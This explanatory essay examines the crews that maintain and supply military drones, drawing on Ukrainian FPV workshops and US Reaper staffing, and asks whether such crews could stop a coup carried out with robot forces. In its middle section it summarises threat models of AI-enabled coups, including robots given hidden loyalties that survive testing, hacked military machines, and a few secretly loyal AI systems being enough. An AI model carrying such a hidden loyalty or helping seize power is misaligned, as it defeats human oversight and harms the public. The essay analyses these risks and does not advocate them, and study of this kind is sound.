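# Maintenance and supply of autonomous military forces, and whether their support crews can stop a coup

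## What support crews do, and why coups have needed willing people

A military drone is an aircraft with no one aboard that follows a programmed route or is steered by a person from a distance. A ground robot does similar work on wheels or tracks. According to *Game of drones* (2025), a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, soldiers in Ukraine began flying drones in 2014 to watch enemy positions and correct artillery fire, and from 2015 they also used them to drop explosives. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies began using drones in very large numbers. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, Molloy estimates that Ukraine used up more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

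Autonomous military machines depend on a support tail, which is all the people, parts, power and transport that keep a fighting unit working. The support crew is the smaller group within it who charge, repair, arm, move and update the machines, as distinct from those who fly or command them. People who seized power by force have needed other people to carry the weapons. If machines carry the weapons, a plotter may still have to win over the support crew. How much that would hinder him depends on how many crew members there are, how soon the force would fail without them, and how easily he could bribe, deceive, coerce or replace them.

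### One drone's day

The most common drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, usually into a target, where it explodes. Some are built in factories and others in home workshops, which multiplied early in the war when volunteers raised money for units that the state had not equipped. One of the people who build them in Kyiv is a biophysicist (Beardsley, 2025, *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines*). Soldering an FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025, *Ukraine’s Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*). Border guards who run their own workshop near the front allow two hours for the whole assembly (Glavnoe, *Workshop in Kharkiv*).

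A drone usually reaches its brigade in one piece but not ready to fight. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, describes a marine workshop where one man assembles and solders, another looks after radio repeaters and ground equipment, and a third installs and tests the firmware. This is the software stored in the drone's electronics that runs its motors, radio and navigation. The third man told the agency that even a sound drone flies badly on the wrong settings.

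*From repair to innovation*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty about another frontline workshop, shows most clearly how long this takes. Testing the video, the controls and the motors takes up to five minutes. A technician then spends another 15 to 30 minutes changing the radio frequencies and internal settings, soldering on a firing board, fitting the propellers and sometimes moving the antenna. Drones from an unfamiliar maker take longer, because a team has to drive to a field, set up a ground station and fly them. The team tests 15 or 20 in half a day.

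The next crew member is a driver. Kirichenko, reporting for the British broadcaster LBC, watched one from the 110th Mechanised Brigade load a pickup with FPV drones and explosives after midnight. The truck carried a jammer, which drowns out the control signals of attacking drones with radio noise. The precaution makes sense because a defender often finds it easier to hit the people bringing supplies than the troops in direct combat, as Watling (2025) observes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*.

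A small crew does the rest at the launch site. Kyiv Post's *Drone War, Up Close* describes a unit on a training ground outside Pokrovsk attaching explosives and coils of optical fibre to several drones in under 20 minutes. The fibre replaces radio as the link that carries the control signal. The pilot then launches the drone. Someone must also have charged the batteries by this point. Neither ArmyInform nor *From repair to innovation* says who does this, but it is probably whoever is nearest a working socket or generator.

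FPV drones either hit their target or are lost before reaching it, so recovery and repair concern bomber drones, which drop their load and fly home. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), a technician called Yurii builds and repairs bombers the size of small lawnmowers, and a separate crew drives them away with home-made bombs to drop that night. The workshop in *From repair to innovation* repairs small bombers itself and sends large models, such as the Vampire, back to the manufacturer. One of its engineers fixed a video fault in an hour, whereas sending the faulty batch back would have taken two days in one direction alone.

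When drones are used up, they have to be replaced, and the supply work starts again. Since June 2025, brigades in important sectors have ordered FPV drones directly from selected makers through a defence ministry platform. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred a month and could use about 2,500.

### Which machines come back

Whether a machine returns decides what kind of tail it has.

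| Machine | What it does | Expended or maintained |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Flies into a target and explodes | Expended, normally on its first attack |
| Reconnaissance quadcopter | Carries a camera on four rotors; often a commercial model | Maintained until the enemy, jamming or an accident claims it |
| Heavy bomber drone | Drops explosives or carries supplies on several large rotors | Maintained between flights |
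| Large fixed-wing drone | Flies far on wings, to watch or to strike | Maintained if it lands again, like the American Reaper; expended if it is a one-way strike drone |
| Ground robot | Carries supplies, or in some cases a weapon, over land | Maintained, though losses can be heavy |

Some machines fit more than one of these classes. Ptak (2026), a correspondent for the Washington Times, spent a night with a crew whose heavy quadcopter could either deliver supplies or drop bombs. It reached the Russian positions in under ten minutes, so the crew could in principle reload it and send it out many times a night. A machine's service interval is the time it can work before someone must recharge, rearm or repair it. This interval is short for small electric aircraft.

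Expendable machines far outnumber the rest. ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute, reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry delivered over 1.2 million drones in the first eleven months of 2024. These included some 40,000 reconnaissance multirotors, 5,000 fixed-wing reconnaissance aircraft and about 6,000 long-range strike drones. The remainder, more than 95 per cent, must be largely FPV drones.

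The word "maintenance" is a little misleading for most of what Ukraine flies, because an FPV force depends on deliveries and on half an hour of bench work for each new drone. If deliveries stop, its pilots can keep flying without any decline until stocks run out. A bomber force that lost its mechanics would decline gradually, as each breakdown took another aircraft out of use. Ukrainian units also increasingly use ground robots to carry supplies, which does one support job but creates several others.

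### Operators, support crews and factory workers

Three groups of people could stop a force in different ways, and writing about drones tends not to distinguish them. Operators fly or drive the machines and attack when ordered. Support crews work near the machines, in frontline workshops, on supply trucks and at launch sites. Depot and factory workers are further back, and include the volunteers in Kyiv basements and people in other countries. OSW found that China had made 98 per cent of the drones under seven kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024.

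A pilot who refuses an order stops one attack at once. When a support crew refuses, flights can continue until the pilots use up the armed drones and charged batteries on hand, which might take hours or days. If the depots are full, factory workers can strike for a week without anyone at the front noticing. They are also the least likely to know what a particular drone is for. Whether workers could halt a robot army therefore depends on which workers refuse and how much stock lies between them and the launch site.

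The same person may belong to more than one group. The Pulitzer Center profiled a former internet moderator who loaded drones, then commanded a crew, and then became an engineer in a workshop. One person interviewed by Matlack and colleagues both taught at a drone school and flew combat missions. That flexibility helps an army at war, and it would also help a commander facing a walkout, since pilots who can do repairs could fill in for technicians who had left.

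Most of this evidence suggests that the skills are not very rare. ArmyInform's marine said that today even someone with no special background can build a decent FPV drone, and his brigade staffed its workshop with soldiers who already knew electronics. The chief drone technician of a National Guard unit told 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, that he had been a bartender before the invasion. But Ukraine's drone units fly over 250 models, by OSW's count, and much of what a good technician knows is specific to the few dozen in his own workshop. A newcomer could learn to solder in days and still send up drones on the wrong frequency. The marine wanted the army to settle on a handful of models with common settings, which would speed up his work and also make him easier to replace.

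### Counting the tail

Armies have long measured support with the tooth-to-tail ratio, which compares the number of troops in combat roles with the number in all other roles. McGrath (2007) calculated this ratio for American deployments from 1917 to 2005 in *The Other End of the Spear*, a study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute. Since 1941, combat troops have averaged 32.5 per cent of the deployed force, or roughly one for every two others. This average is rough, because McGrath used the midpoint between his highest and lowest figures. The share ranged from 39 per cent in Europe in 1945 to 25 per cent in Iraq in 2005. In Vietnam the ratio was the usual one to two, despite that deployment's reputation for having too many support troops.

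Machines seem to have increased the share of soldiers in non-combat roles. The combat share fell most between 1918 and 1945, from 53 per cent to 39 per cent, and McGrath attributes this drop to the army putting its troops in vehicles. Headquarters accounted for more of the drop than mechanics and supply troops did, growing by eight percentage points while logistics and camp services grew by six.

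The share of combat troops in a force depends on who is counted. McGrath found that in January 2005 combat troops made up 40 per cent of the US Army's soldiers in Iraq, but only 25 per cent of the total once he added civilian contractors and the troops at the supporting base in Kuwait. He also warns of work "out of hide", in which combat soldiers do support tasks while the books still list them as fighters. Ukraine's drone workshops developed this way. When Texty's reporter visited, the army had no official post of drone engineer; Molloy reports that it has since created specialties for both operating and supporting particular types of drone. The early rosters would therefore have greatly understated the need for technicians.

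A count of people per machine is even more misleading, because it depends on the period. Euromaidan Press visited a workshop where ten men prepare 60 to 70 combat-ready drones a day, or six to seven drones per worker. At that pace they would prepare about 1,950 in 30 days, or 195 per worker. Both ratios are correct, but neither gives the number of drones fit to fly on a given night, which depends on attrition, the steady loss of machines to the enemy, jamming, accidents and breakdown.

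*From repair to innovation* puts the time to prepare a drone at 20 to 35 minutes. At that rate, a technician working 12 to 14 hours a day could in theory prepare between 20 and 40. The Euromaidan workshop manages six or seven per man. The two places do different jobs, so the gap proves little by itself, but it suggests that adding up the minutes spent on each drone would badly understate the labour. Technicians also repair ground stations, track down unusual faults and build experimental parts.

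Anyone counting the crew for machines that come back also has to say how many machines the crew keeps working. A crew of ten might look after one aircraft that flies twice a week, or several that take turns so that one is always in the air. They also have to say whether they include the analysts who study the video and the commanders who choose the targets. Headquarters made up between 16 and 38 per cent of the force in McGrath's cases since 1941, so leaving it out can change the answer by a third. A Ukrainian commander told Matlack and colleagues that 80 per cent of the people involved in the war are civilians. His general point was probably right, but nobody can use his figure to work out staffing without knowing whom he counted.

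These ratios may also overstate the support a coup needs, because McGrath studied armies overseas, which had to build camps, run ports and ship supplies across an ocean. A force that seizes its own capital already has barracks, roads and mains electricity. For three days, it may be able to operate with a small fraction of its official support personnel.

### What a coup leader needs from other people

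A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often in the military, to seize executive power. It differs from an invasion or a popular revolution because insiders carry it out. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement an action needs to go ahead. Political scientists use the term mainly for bodies that can block a law, such as a second chamber or a coalition party, but it also fits anyone a plotter cannot do without.

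To hold a capital, a coup leader needs people to drive the armoured vehicles to the ministry, guard the arrested ministers, occupy the television studio and still be at their posts the next morning. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report mainly about whether advanced AI could remove this need for other people, starts from the observation that even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Each of those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn the other side. A coup leader therefore has to find enough soldiers who will obey plainly illegal orders. He has to sound them out in secret, and a single wrong guess about whom to trust can end the attempt.

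A coup plotter does not need many willing soldiers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The plotter needs only inaction from the rest of the army, which is much easier to get. An officer who stays in barracks until he sees who is winning has broken no obvious rule and risked little, and if enough officers do the same, the few battalions are sufficient. Disapproval is therefore a weak obstacle unless it leads someone to act or exists within the units the plotter is counting on.

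Support crews could matter on both sides of a coup. Those who maintain the plotter's drones can block the coup if the drones would stop working without them within the hours or days it takes, and if nobody else can do the work. A loyal commander who decides to intervene also needs technicians to charge batteries and arm aircraft, and if they stay at home to see who wins, they make the plotter's task easier.

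## The dispute over whether a robot army still needs human cooperation

In a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a single person stage a coup without help from anyone else. In a 2013 debate over a similar idea on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one user objected that even a robot that picks its own targets needs somebody to fuel, load and launch it. Whether this objection defeats the Forethought argument depends mostly on which jobs the robots can do.

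### The Forethought argument

Forethought starts from a coup plotter's need for willing soldiers. It argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general planning a coup would have to overcome his soldiers' own objections and their fear that the rest of the army would stop them.

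The next premise is that robots could replace those soldiers. The paper's main concern is systems that can control robots and drones well enough to take over a soldier's work completely. It predicts that armies will be cautious about such systems, but that competition between states will push armies to deploy them anyway.

Robots would help a plotter only if they obeyed him, and the authors describe four ways he could arrange that. A head of state could insist that the machines put his orders above the law. A developer could give them a hidden loyalty that survives testing. A hacker could take over machines that an army already uses. A small group with sole access to very capable AI could build its own robot force in secret.

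The last premise is that the force can be small. Forethought takes its examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Because these are all successful coups, they show that a few soldiers can be enough, but not how often they are. French troops also returned M'Ba to office within days, so the Gabon coup doesn't show that such a small force can keep power.

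In an interview about the report on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Davidson explained why so few can be enough. He drew on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to be on the winning side, because nobody wants a bloodbath within the army. The plotter therefore has to make them all expect the coup to succeed, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support him. Officers who dislike him keep quiet because they cannot safely find out how many of their colleagues agree. Davidson thought it would be enough if 10 per cent of the AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

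### What the report assumes about support

The main text of the report does not discuss maintaining, repairing or supplying a robot army, because the introduction assumes that the AI in question could control robots that replace manual labourers as well as soldiers. Robots that can do any labourer's job can also change a battery or solder an antenna, so they would replace the support crew along with the infantry. The report treats strikes the same way, assuming that a new ruler could replace strikers with AI workers.

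They have therefore assumed an answer to the support objection without arguing for it. That is fair in a study of very advanced AI, and they acknowledge that today's systems are far less capable. They cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. An hourly cost is of little help in judging whether a robot could trace a video fault in a drone from an unfamiliar maker, and they concede that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

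The paper points out that a plotter does not need to automate the whole army, but it considers only an army in which some units consist of robots and others of people. It leaves out units in which robots fight and people repair them. Such units seem a likelier intermediate stage, given that Ukraine's machines already carry the explosives while people still do the soldering. A plotter with such a unit no longer has to persuade riflemen, but he still depends on technicians.

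How much he depends on them varies with how he gained control of the machines:

- If he is the head of state, the crews have been servicing his robots lawfully for months and may notice nothing odd until the robots move.
- If a developer has given the robots a hidden loyalty, the crews will service them in good faith.
- A hacker also gets machines that somebody else has charged and armed, but those crews owe him nothing and stand close enough to pull out the batteries.
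- The secret builder would be worst off without robot labour, because he would have to recruit every mechanic himself and keep them all quiet.

The report proposes safeguards that concern the people who build and command the machines and do not rely on mechanics refusing to cooperate. It recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, require several officers to approve large operations, and fit a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI.

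Davidson was slightly more cautious later, telling Filan that fully replacing soldiers with robots was "the most extreme case". He also described a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with it, and suggested that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a government lacks. This again assumes that AI can do those people's jobs.

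The 2026 LessWrong post *the coup that arrived early*, a critical reading of the report, argues that events have already begun to confirm the report. It cites the AI company Anthropic's announcements of its model Claude Mythos Preview and of Project Glasswing. Both announcements concern software, so they may well strengthen the case that someone could hack an army's robots, but they are not evidence that one robot can service another.

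### The exchange on LessWrong

The earlier argument took place under *Near-Term Risk*, a LessWrong post published no later than 1 July 2013. The post discussed a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez about lethal autonomy, a machine's ability to select and attack a target without a human decision. Suarez feared that such machines would let a few people concentrate a great deal of power. The post added that human soldiers can revolt against a tyrant, whereas drones are completely obedient.

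One reply was that a tyrant might need fewer people than before but would still need many for logistics, maintenance and programming. A defender of the post estimated how many by assuming that a robot army would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had employees (171,700). That makes 269,511 people, or 0.22 per cent of the 120,022,084 Americans fit for military service. The defender did not know how many more people maintenance would take, and doubled the figure to 0.44 per cent to be safe.

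Another participant, whom others in the thread call Rolf, objected to the denominator. He wrote that the American armed forces number a few million, so 5 per cent would be a much better estimate. The defender answered that the question was how many Americans might fight against a robot army, and that all those fit for service might do so. The percentages follow, with a force of 3 million added as a plainer reading of "a few million".

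| Compared with | Builders only (269,511) | Builders and maintenance (539,022) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 million Americans fit for service | 0.22% | 0.45% |
| 5.4 million, the force that Rolf's 5 per cent implies | 5% | 10% |
| 3 million | 9% | 18% |

The defender's division is right, apart from a small rounding error in the doubled figure, but the inputs are arbitrary because the payrolls of Microsoft and Boeing have no connection with any particular number of robots. Later in the thread the defender asked how long it would take to build 100 million robots. If 269,511 people maintained that many, each would look after about 371. At the pace of the Euromaidan workshop, one person would take eight weeks to service them all. Ground robots might need attention less often than FPV drones, but nobody in the thread gave a reason to think that doubling was enough.

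For judging the risk of a coup, the number of people who could stop it is more useful than either share. The share of all fit Americans would matter in a war between the robots and the population, and the share of the armed forces would help in comparing how much labour the two kinds of army need. 539,022 people is far more than the ten soldiers in Ghana, but most of the builders would have finished their work long before the coup, believing they were arming a lawful government.

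The defender saw this too, and pointed out that a country could build a robot army for ordinary reasons and then elect the wrong president. Assuming a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous winner at each election, the defender calculated a 62.5 per cent chance of getting one within a lifetime. That figure is too high because it simply adds up the chances from twelve and a half elections. On the same assumption, the chance is 1 − 0.95^12.5, or about 47 per cent, which is not "more likely than not". The 5 per cent was also a guess. Still, the scenario does not require anyone to recruit hundreds of thousands of conspirators, and it resembles the first of Forethought's four routes.

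The two sides also disagreed about who would work for a tyrant. The defender said that one person in 20 is a sociopath, while the robot army would need only one in 200 people. Another participant replied that dictators have not had to rely on sociopaths, and cited a German police battalion of ordinary men, most of whom took part in massacres. This reply corrects the defender's assumption about sociopaths but makes it more plausible that the army could find enough workers, since people would feel much less guilt about changing a drone's battery than about shooting civilians.

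### Lethal autonomy and operational autonomy

Rolf's more important objection was that the defender had confused lethal autonomy with operational autonomy, which is a force's ability to keep itself deployed, supplied and repaired without human labour. Lethal autonomy removes only the human decision to fire. People still decide where to send the robot, take it there, and supply its fuel and ammunition. On this view, the robot is a weapon whose operator happens to be far away when it kills, and a commander must still convince the people who deploy and supply it that the work needs doing.

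The distinction holds, but operational autonomy comes in degrees. Rolf claimed that a Predator drone needs more people than a fighter jet, and others answered that the comparison changes if one counts flying hours instead of aircraft. If each technician can support more flying hours, a coup plotter has fewer people to win over, even if the force can never do without technicians.

Another participant in the thread expected the US Air Force to remove people from decisions during an individual aircraft's flights by about 2045, give or take five years. The same participant expected it to remove them from the running of a whole squadron, including its maintenance, by about 2065, with the same margin. Davidson and his co-authors write that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and their scenarios have robots taking over physical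 work as well. The two sides could therefore agree about the long run and still disagree about the period when machines can fight without people but still need people to look after them. If that period lasts twenty years, support crews are worth studying as a check on power, but there may be little to study if robots can repair drones soon after they can operate them.

### Whether robots could coerce their crews

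The defender answered that, in the period in between, whoever controlled the killer robots could use them to coerce the maintenance and logistics workers. Rolf thought this absurd, because the commander would be telling a crew to start up the drones on its own base so that those drones could shoot the crew. If he threatened the crew with drones from the next base, he would be starting a civil war within his own forces. Rolf also asked why any of this would work better with drones than with rifles.

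He oversimplifies the threat by assuming that the drones sit idle until the crew switches them on. An army on alert always has some machines charged and armed, and a plotter who takes control of those can threaten the crew at once, for as long as the batteries last. The remark about civil war is stronger. If Singh is right that a coup succeeds by appearing to have already succeeded, the plotter can hardly risk being seen attacking an air base.

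The defender then offered four methods. A tyrant could exploit a national crisis, as Hitler did. He could have the crews operate the drones for a good cause and tighten his rule so gradually that they never found the moment to refuse. He could rely on obedience, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram found surprisingly strong when he told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks. Or he could start with a few loyal people, use their drones to coerce a larger group into running more drones, and repeat this. Rolf replied that a tyrant could use the same methods with rifles.

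The first three work on people and do not require robots. The chain of coercion depends on numbers. Suppose that each worker keeps m robots running and that each robot can guard g workers. A group of L loyal workers can then guard m × g × L others, so the chain grows only if m × g is greater than one. If it takes two workers to keep one robot running, m is a half and each robot has to guard more than two people. A man with a rifle can also guard several workers, so the chain could grow with human guards too. But every human guard has to be willing, and the workers might persuade a conscript to change sides, which they could not do with a robot.

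Coercion also has a practical limit that neither side raised. Robot guards could not easily force a technician to do good work, even if they could keep him working. A guard would need to know as much as the technician to notice that a drone had the wrong settings. If the crew also serviced its own guards, it could sabotage them. To prevent this, a careful plotter would have each crew service the robots that guard a different crew, and would stop the crews from talking to each other.

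### Five questions

The disagreement leaves five things to find out about any real force:

1. How many people does it need? A larger crew is harder to recruit in secret. If each person had a one per cent chance of reporting the plotter, he could approach ten people and have a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, but with a hundred people it would be 37 per cent. A small crew is easier to bribe, though each refusal costs the plotter more.
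2. How soon does the force feel their absence? Rolf was right that someone has to load and fuel the machines, but they may have done it yesterday. This depends on the service interval, the losses and the stocks.
3. Can the plotter replace them? Forethought's answer is robots. Pilots who can solder, newly trained conscripts and foreign contractors could also do some of the work.
4. Do they know what they are serving? The defender imagined a leader who told his workers they were building something else and had a very small team add the lethal parts at the end. This is compartmentalization, the practice of dividing work so that each person knows only their own part and not its purpose. Crews that learn the truth only after the coup have lost their chance to prevent it.
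5. Can they act together? The defender thought people would comply with a tyrant if they did not realise that most others opposed him, which is very close to Singh's account of why officers keep quiet. One mechanic who stays at home is absent without leave. If a whole base stays at home and the news gets out, other units may conclude that the coup is failing, even while the robots are still running.

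A bad answer to some of these questions can cancel out good answers to the others. An irreplaceable crew of a thousand can't stop a coup if its members find out a week too late, and a fully informed crew can do little if the plotter has a replacement crew ready. The fourth question is especially hard to answer when a head of state seizes power gradually. Davidson told Filan that Venezuela went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state as checks on its leader were slowly removed, with no clear date for the coup. A technician servicing the president's robots in such a country would be acting legally throughout.

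### A day and a month

A calculation with invented figures can illustrate the second question. A plotter has 100 robots, all serviced just before the coup, and loses 10 per cent of those remaining each day to attrition, which leaves 100 × 0.9^t after t days. Each robot stops working 48 hours after its last service.

| Time since the coup began | Robots working if crews service them but none are replaced | Robots working if nobody services them |
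|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 90 |
| 3 days | 73 | 0 |
| 1 week | 48 | 0 |
| 30 days | 4 | 0 |

The crew makes no difference on the first day but is decisive by the third. By the end of the month, even a diligent crew would have only four robots left to service, so the plotter would also need factories. To keep his force at 100, he would need ten new robots a day, or 300 in a month.

The assumed loss of ten per cent a day is heavy. In a quiet capital it might be one per cent, which would leave 74 robots after a month, and the service interval would then be the main constraint. If the crew had serviced the robots in turn over the previous two days, as a real crew probably would, half of them would stop within the first 24 hours. The plotter could make the robots last longer by rationing them. A hundred robots that can each work for 48 hours provide 4,800 hours in total. If ten at a time were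 enough to guard the palace and he could switch off the rest, they would last 20 days, ignoring losses. Small electric drones run down far too quickly to be left flying overhead, but he could keep a stock of them charged on the ground.

A plotter who only needs to get through the first day can often do without his support crew if somebody prepared the machines beforehand. In a fictional scenario in the report, the head of an American AI project has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The scenario ends there, but if the officers watching accept that he has won, he may not need the robots the next day.

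If others do not accept the coup, its leader has to keep a force in the streets for weeks, which requires technicians, spare parts and electricity. But the longer he stays in power, the more he resembles an ordinary government, with money to pay technicians and time to train new ones. Support crews would have the most influence in the first days, after the robots' batteries have run down but before the rest of the army has decided whom to obey.

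## American Predator and Reaper drones: how many people keep one in the air

The Predator and the larger Reaper are propeller-driven American drones that can watch the ground for many hours and fire missiles. The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 and kept the Reaper. A participant in the LessWrong debate wrote that a Predator needs 168 people, a Reaper 180, and an F-16, a fighter with its pilot aboard, only 100. The drone and F-16 figures count different things, so they don't by themselves show that taking the pilot out of the cockpit gives a coup leader more people to win over.

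### Where the figures come from

The usual wording of the staffing claim comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). Citing the Air Force, the newspaper reported that it takes about 168 people to keep a single Predator aloft for 24 hours. It put the figure at 300 for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, and at fewer than 100 "per mission" for the F-16.

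Wheeler's critical study of the aircraft, *MQ-9 Reaper Drone*, traces the figure of 168 people to a slide in an undated briefing by Lieutenant General Dave Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief. The entries on the slide add up to 171, or 177 in a surge, but the difference is too small to matter. These totals are for one combat air patrol, which Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, defines as one aircraft in the air over its objective. The Air Force allots four aircraft to each patrol so that they can take turns, which works out to about 43 people per aircraft.

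The figure of 180 is also for a patrol. When the Air Force reached its target of 65 patrols, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, citing an official release, that each one took roughly 180 airmen, whether it flew Predators or Reapers. The magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 for either type, and Barclay's *Busted, top 10 RPA myths debunked*, an Air Force public affairs article, gives nearly 200. So there is little reason to think that a Reaper needs twelve more people than a Predator. The numbers probably differ because the Air Force counted at different times and defined "support" differently.

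The size of a Global Hawk patrol depends heavily on whether intelligence staff are counted. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a patrol took around 260 people, about 160 of whom were analysts studying the images. The remaining 100 or so are no more than a Reaper patrol needs, excluding its own intelligence staff.

### The jobs behind the number

Wheeler gives the breakdown from Deptula's slide. A sensor operator, who works the cameras and other sensors, sits beside the pilot.

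| Group | People | Included in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 43 | 7 pilots and 7 sensor operators |
| Launch, recovery and maintenance | 59 | 6 more pilots and sensor operators |
| Intelligence processing | 66 | 14 maintenance staff |
| Other equipment | 3 | |
| Total for one patrol of four aircraft | 171 | |

The breakdown has no separate line for communications staff. Barclay lists communications maintainers and mission intelligence personnel among the jobs, and some of them are probably in the 29 mission control posts that Wheeler does not explain.

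Only 20 of the 171 people fly the aircraft or work its sensors. The launch group has another 53, or about 13 per aircraft, most of them presumably mechanics, weapons loaders and others who handle the aircraft itself. This group is the closest to the support crew of a Ukrainian drone unit. Analysts are the largest group, but a plotter who only wanted armed drones to be seen over the capital might not need any of them.

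The crew numbers look high because each patrol runs around the clock. By 2016, according to Norton, the Air Force was assigning ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol. A week has 168 hours, so each pair spends about 17 of them at the controls. That leaves time for days off, leave, administrative duties and professional education. A plotter who wanted a patrol for three days could cancel all of that and run three pairs in eight-hour shifts, using six people instead of twenty. He could probably use fewer mechanics too, but how many fewer is harder to say, since only some repairs can wait three days.

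### One flight, several places

The Air Force splits control of each flight between crews in different countries, an arrangement it calls remote split operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). A launch and recovery crew at an overseas base handles takeoff and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over an electronic link.

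The local crew is there because commands sent by satellite arrive slightly late, a delay that matters little at 15,000 feet but a great deal just above a runway. Dividing the work this way keeps most of the crews at home and lets the Air Force fly aircraft in several regions from one base. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes how, at the start of a mission, the pilot, sensor operator and intelligence coordinator take their seats in the control station while the launch crew near the battlefield prepares the aircraft for takeoff.

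A Predator mission over Afghanistan in February 2010 shows how little people can know about the effects of their own work. The pilot was in Nevada, the soldiers he was protecting were in Afghanistan, and the analysts watching his video were in Florida, led by a civilian employee of the company SAIC. She reported possible weapons in a convoy, but also children, whom she later described as adolescents. An Army captain, relying partly on her analysis, ordered an airstrike that killed at least 15 Afghans. According to the Los Angeles Times, she had no direct contact with the captain and was surprised to learn of the attack. The division of labour had kept her from knowing what her reports would lead to, without anyone deceiving her, and a plotter could count on the same ignorance among many of the 171.

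The mechanics and launch crews know less about the target but have more power to stop the flying. According to Wheeler, an armed Reaper can stay up for about 14 hours, so if the launch base stopped work, the aircraft in the air would have to come down the same day, and someone would have to land it. If the patrol's other three aircraft were already fuelled and armed, and one willing launch crew remained, the four could fly one after another for at most 56 hours, including travel time. All four would rarely be ready at once, so a launch base that refused to work could end a patrol within about two days, and possibly much sooner.

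### The F-16 comparison, by the hour

The 171 people support a patrol that lasts all day, while the 100 support a fighter mission that lasts a few hours. It is fairer to compare the number of people per hour flown.

Wheeler obtained the Air Force's flying records for 2011, when 69 operational Reapers flew 97,727 hours, an average of 1,416 each. At that rate, four Reapers would have flown 5,665 hours, so 171 people works out to about 30 for every 1,000 flying hours.

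The F-16's flying hours have to be inferred from its costs. Wheeler reports that an F-16C cost $20,809 an hour to fly and $4.8 million a year, which implies about 231 hours a year. If 100 people supported each F-16 and no other aircraft, the F-16 would need about 433 people for every 1,000 hours flown a year, about 14 times the Reaper's figure.

| Basis of comparison | Reaper | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
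| One patrol against one mission | 171 people | Under 100 |
| One aircraft | 43 | Under 100 |
| 1,000 flying hours in a year | 30 | Up to 433 |
| One sortie a day | 154 | Under 100, at wartime rates |

The comparison's weak point is its assumption that 100 people "per mission" means 100 people for each aircraft. The Los Angeles Times does not say what the figure covers, and the same people may well look after several jets. But those 100 people would have to keep 14 F-16s flying at the 2011 rate to match the Reaper's number of people per flying hour. F-16s fly more often in war, and Wheeler notes that they averaged more than one sortie a day in the 1991 Gulf War. At 100 people per jet, an F-16 that flew one three-hour sortie every day would need about 91 people per 1,000 flying hours, still three times as many as the Reaper.

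The F-16 is ahead again in the last row of the table. An armed Reaper's sorties last about 14 hours, so four aircraft together fly only slightly more than one a day. An F-16's ground crew is more useful for launching many separate attacks, and the fighter carries heavier bombs, but a Reaper's crew is more useful for keeping an aircraft overhead all day.

Wheeler judges the cost more harshly because he compares four Reapers at $20.4 million a year with one F-16 at $4.8 million. Per flying hour, the Reaper cost $3,624, about a sixth as much as the F-16. He is right that an hour of Reaper flying is worth little where the enemy has air defences, since the aircraft is slow and cannot defend itself. That weakness might matter little to a coup plotter if the capital's air defence units were waiting to see who won.

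Wheeler also doubts that four aircraft can keep up a continuous patrol. He calculates that they fly a combined 118 hours a week, short of the 168 needed, but he treats a month as exactly four weeks. The annual total works out to 109 hours a week. At that rate, an unbroken patrol would take seven Reapers, and the 171 people assigned to four provided about 15.5 hours of flying a day. GAO defines a patrol, which it calls a combat line, as providing only a "near-continuous" presence.

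The Reaper probably needs far fewer people per hour in the air than the F-16. A coup plotter can therefore watch a city with fewer helpers than he would need with fighters, but a single round-the-clock patrol still takes well over a hundred people at normal staffing.

### Flying without enough people

The Air Force has run this system with serious crew shortages, which gives some idea of how many absences it can absorb. In August 2015, by GAO's count, it had money for 1,168 active-duty Predator and Reaper pilots but had only 908, a gap of 22 per cent. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 posts, a gap of 20 per cent. The shortage of sensor operators grew from under 10 per cent in fiscal year 2016 to 28 per cent in September 2019, when it had 919 for 1,277 posts.

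The Air Force was slow to replace crew members, because a new pilot or sensor operator takes about a year to train and it missed its recruiting target for sensor operators every year from 2015 to 2019. It was also short of instructors, and had based its estimate of how many it needed on a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. To cope, it temporarily shortened the training.

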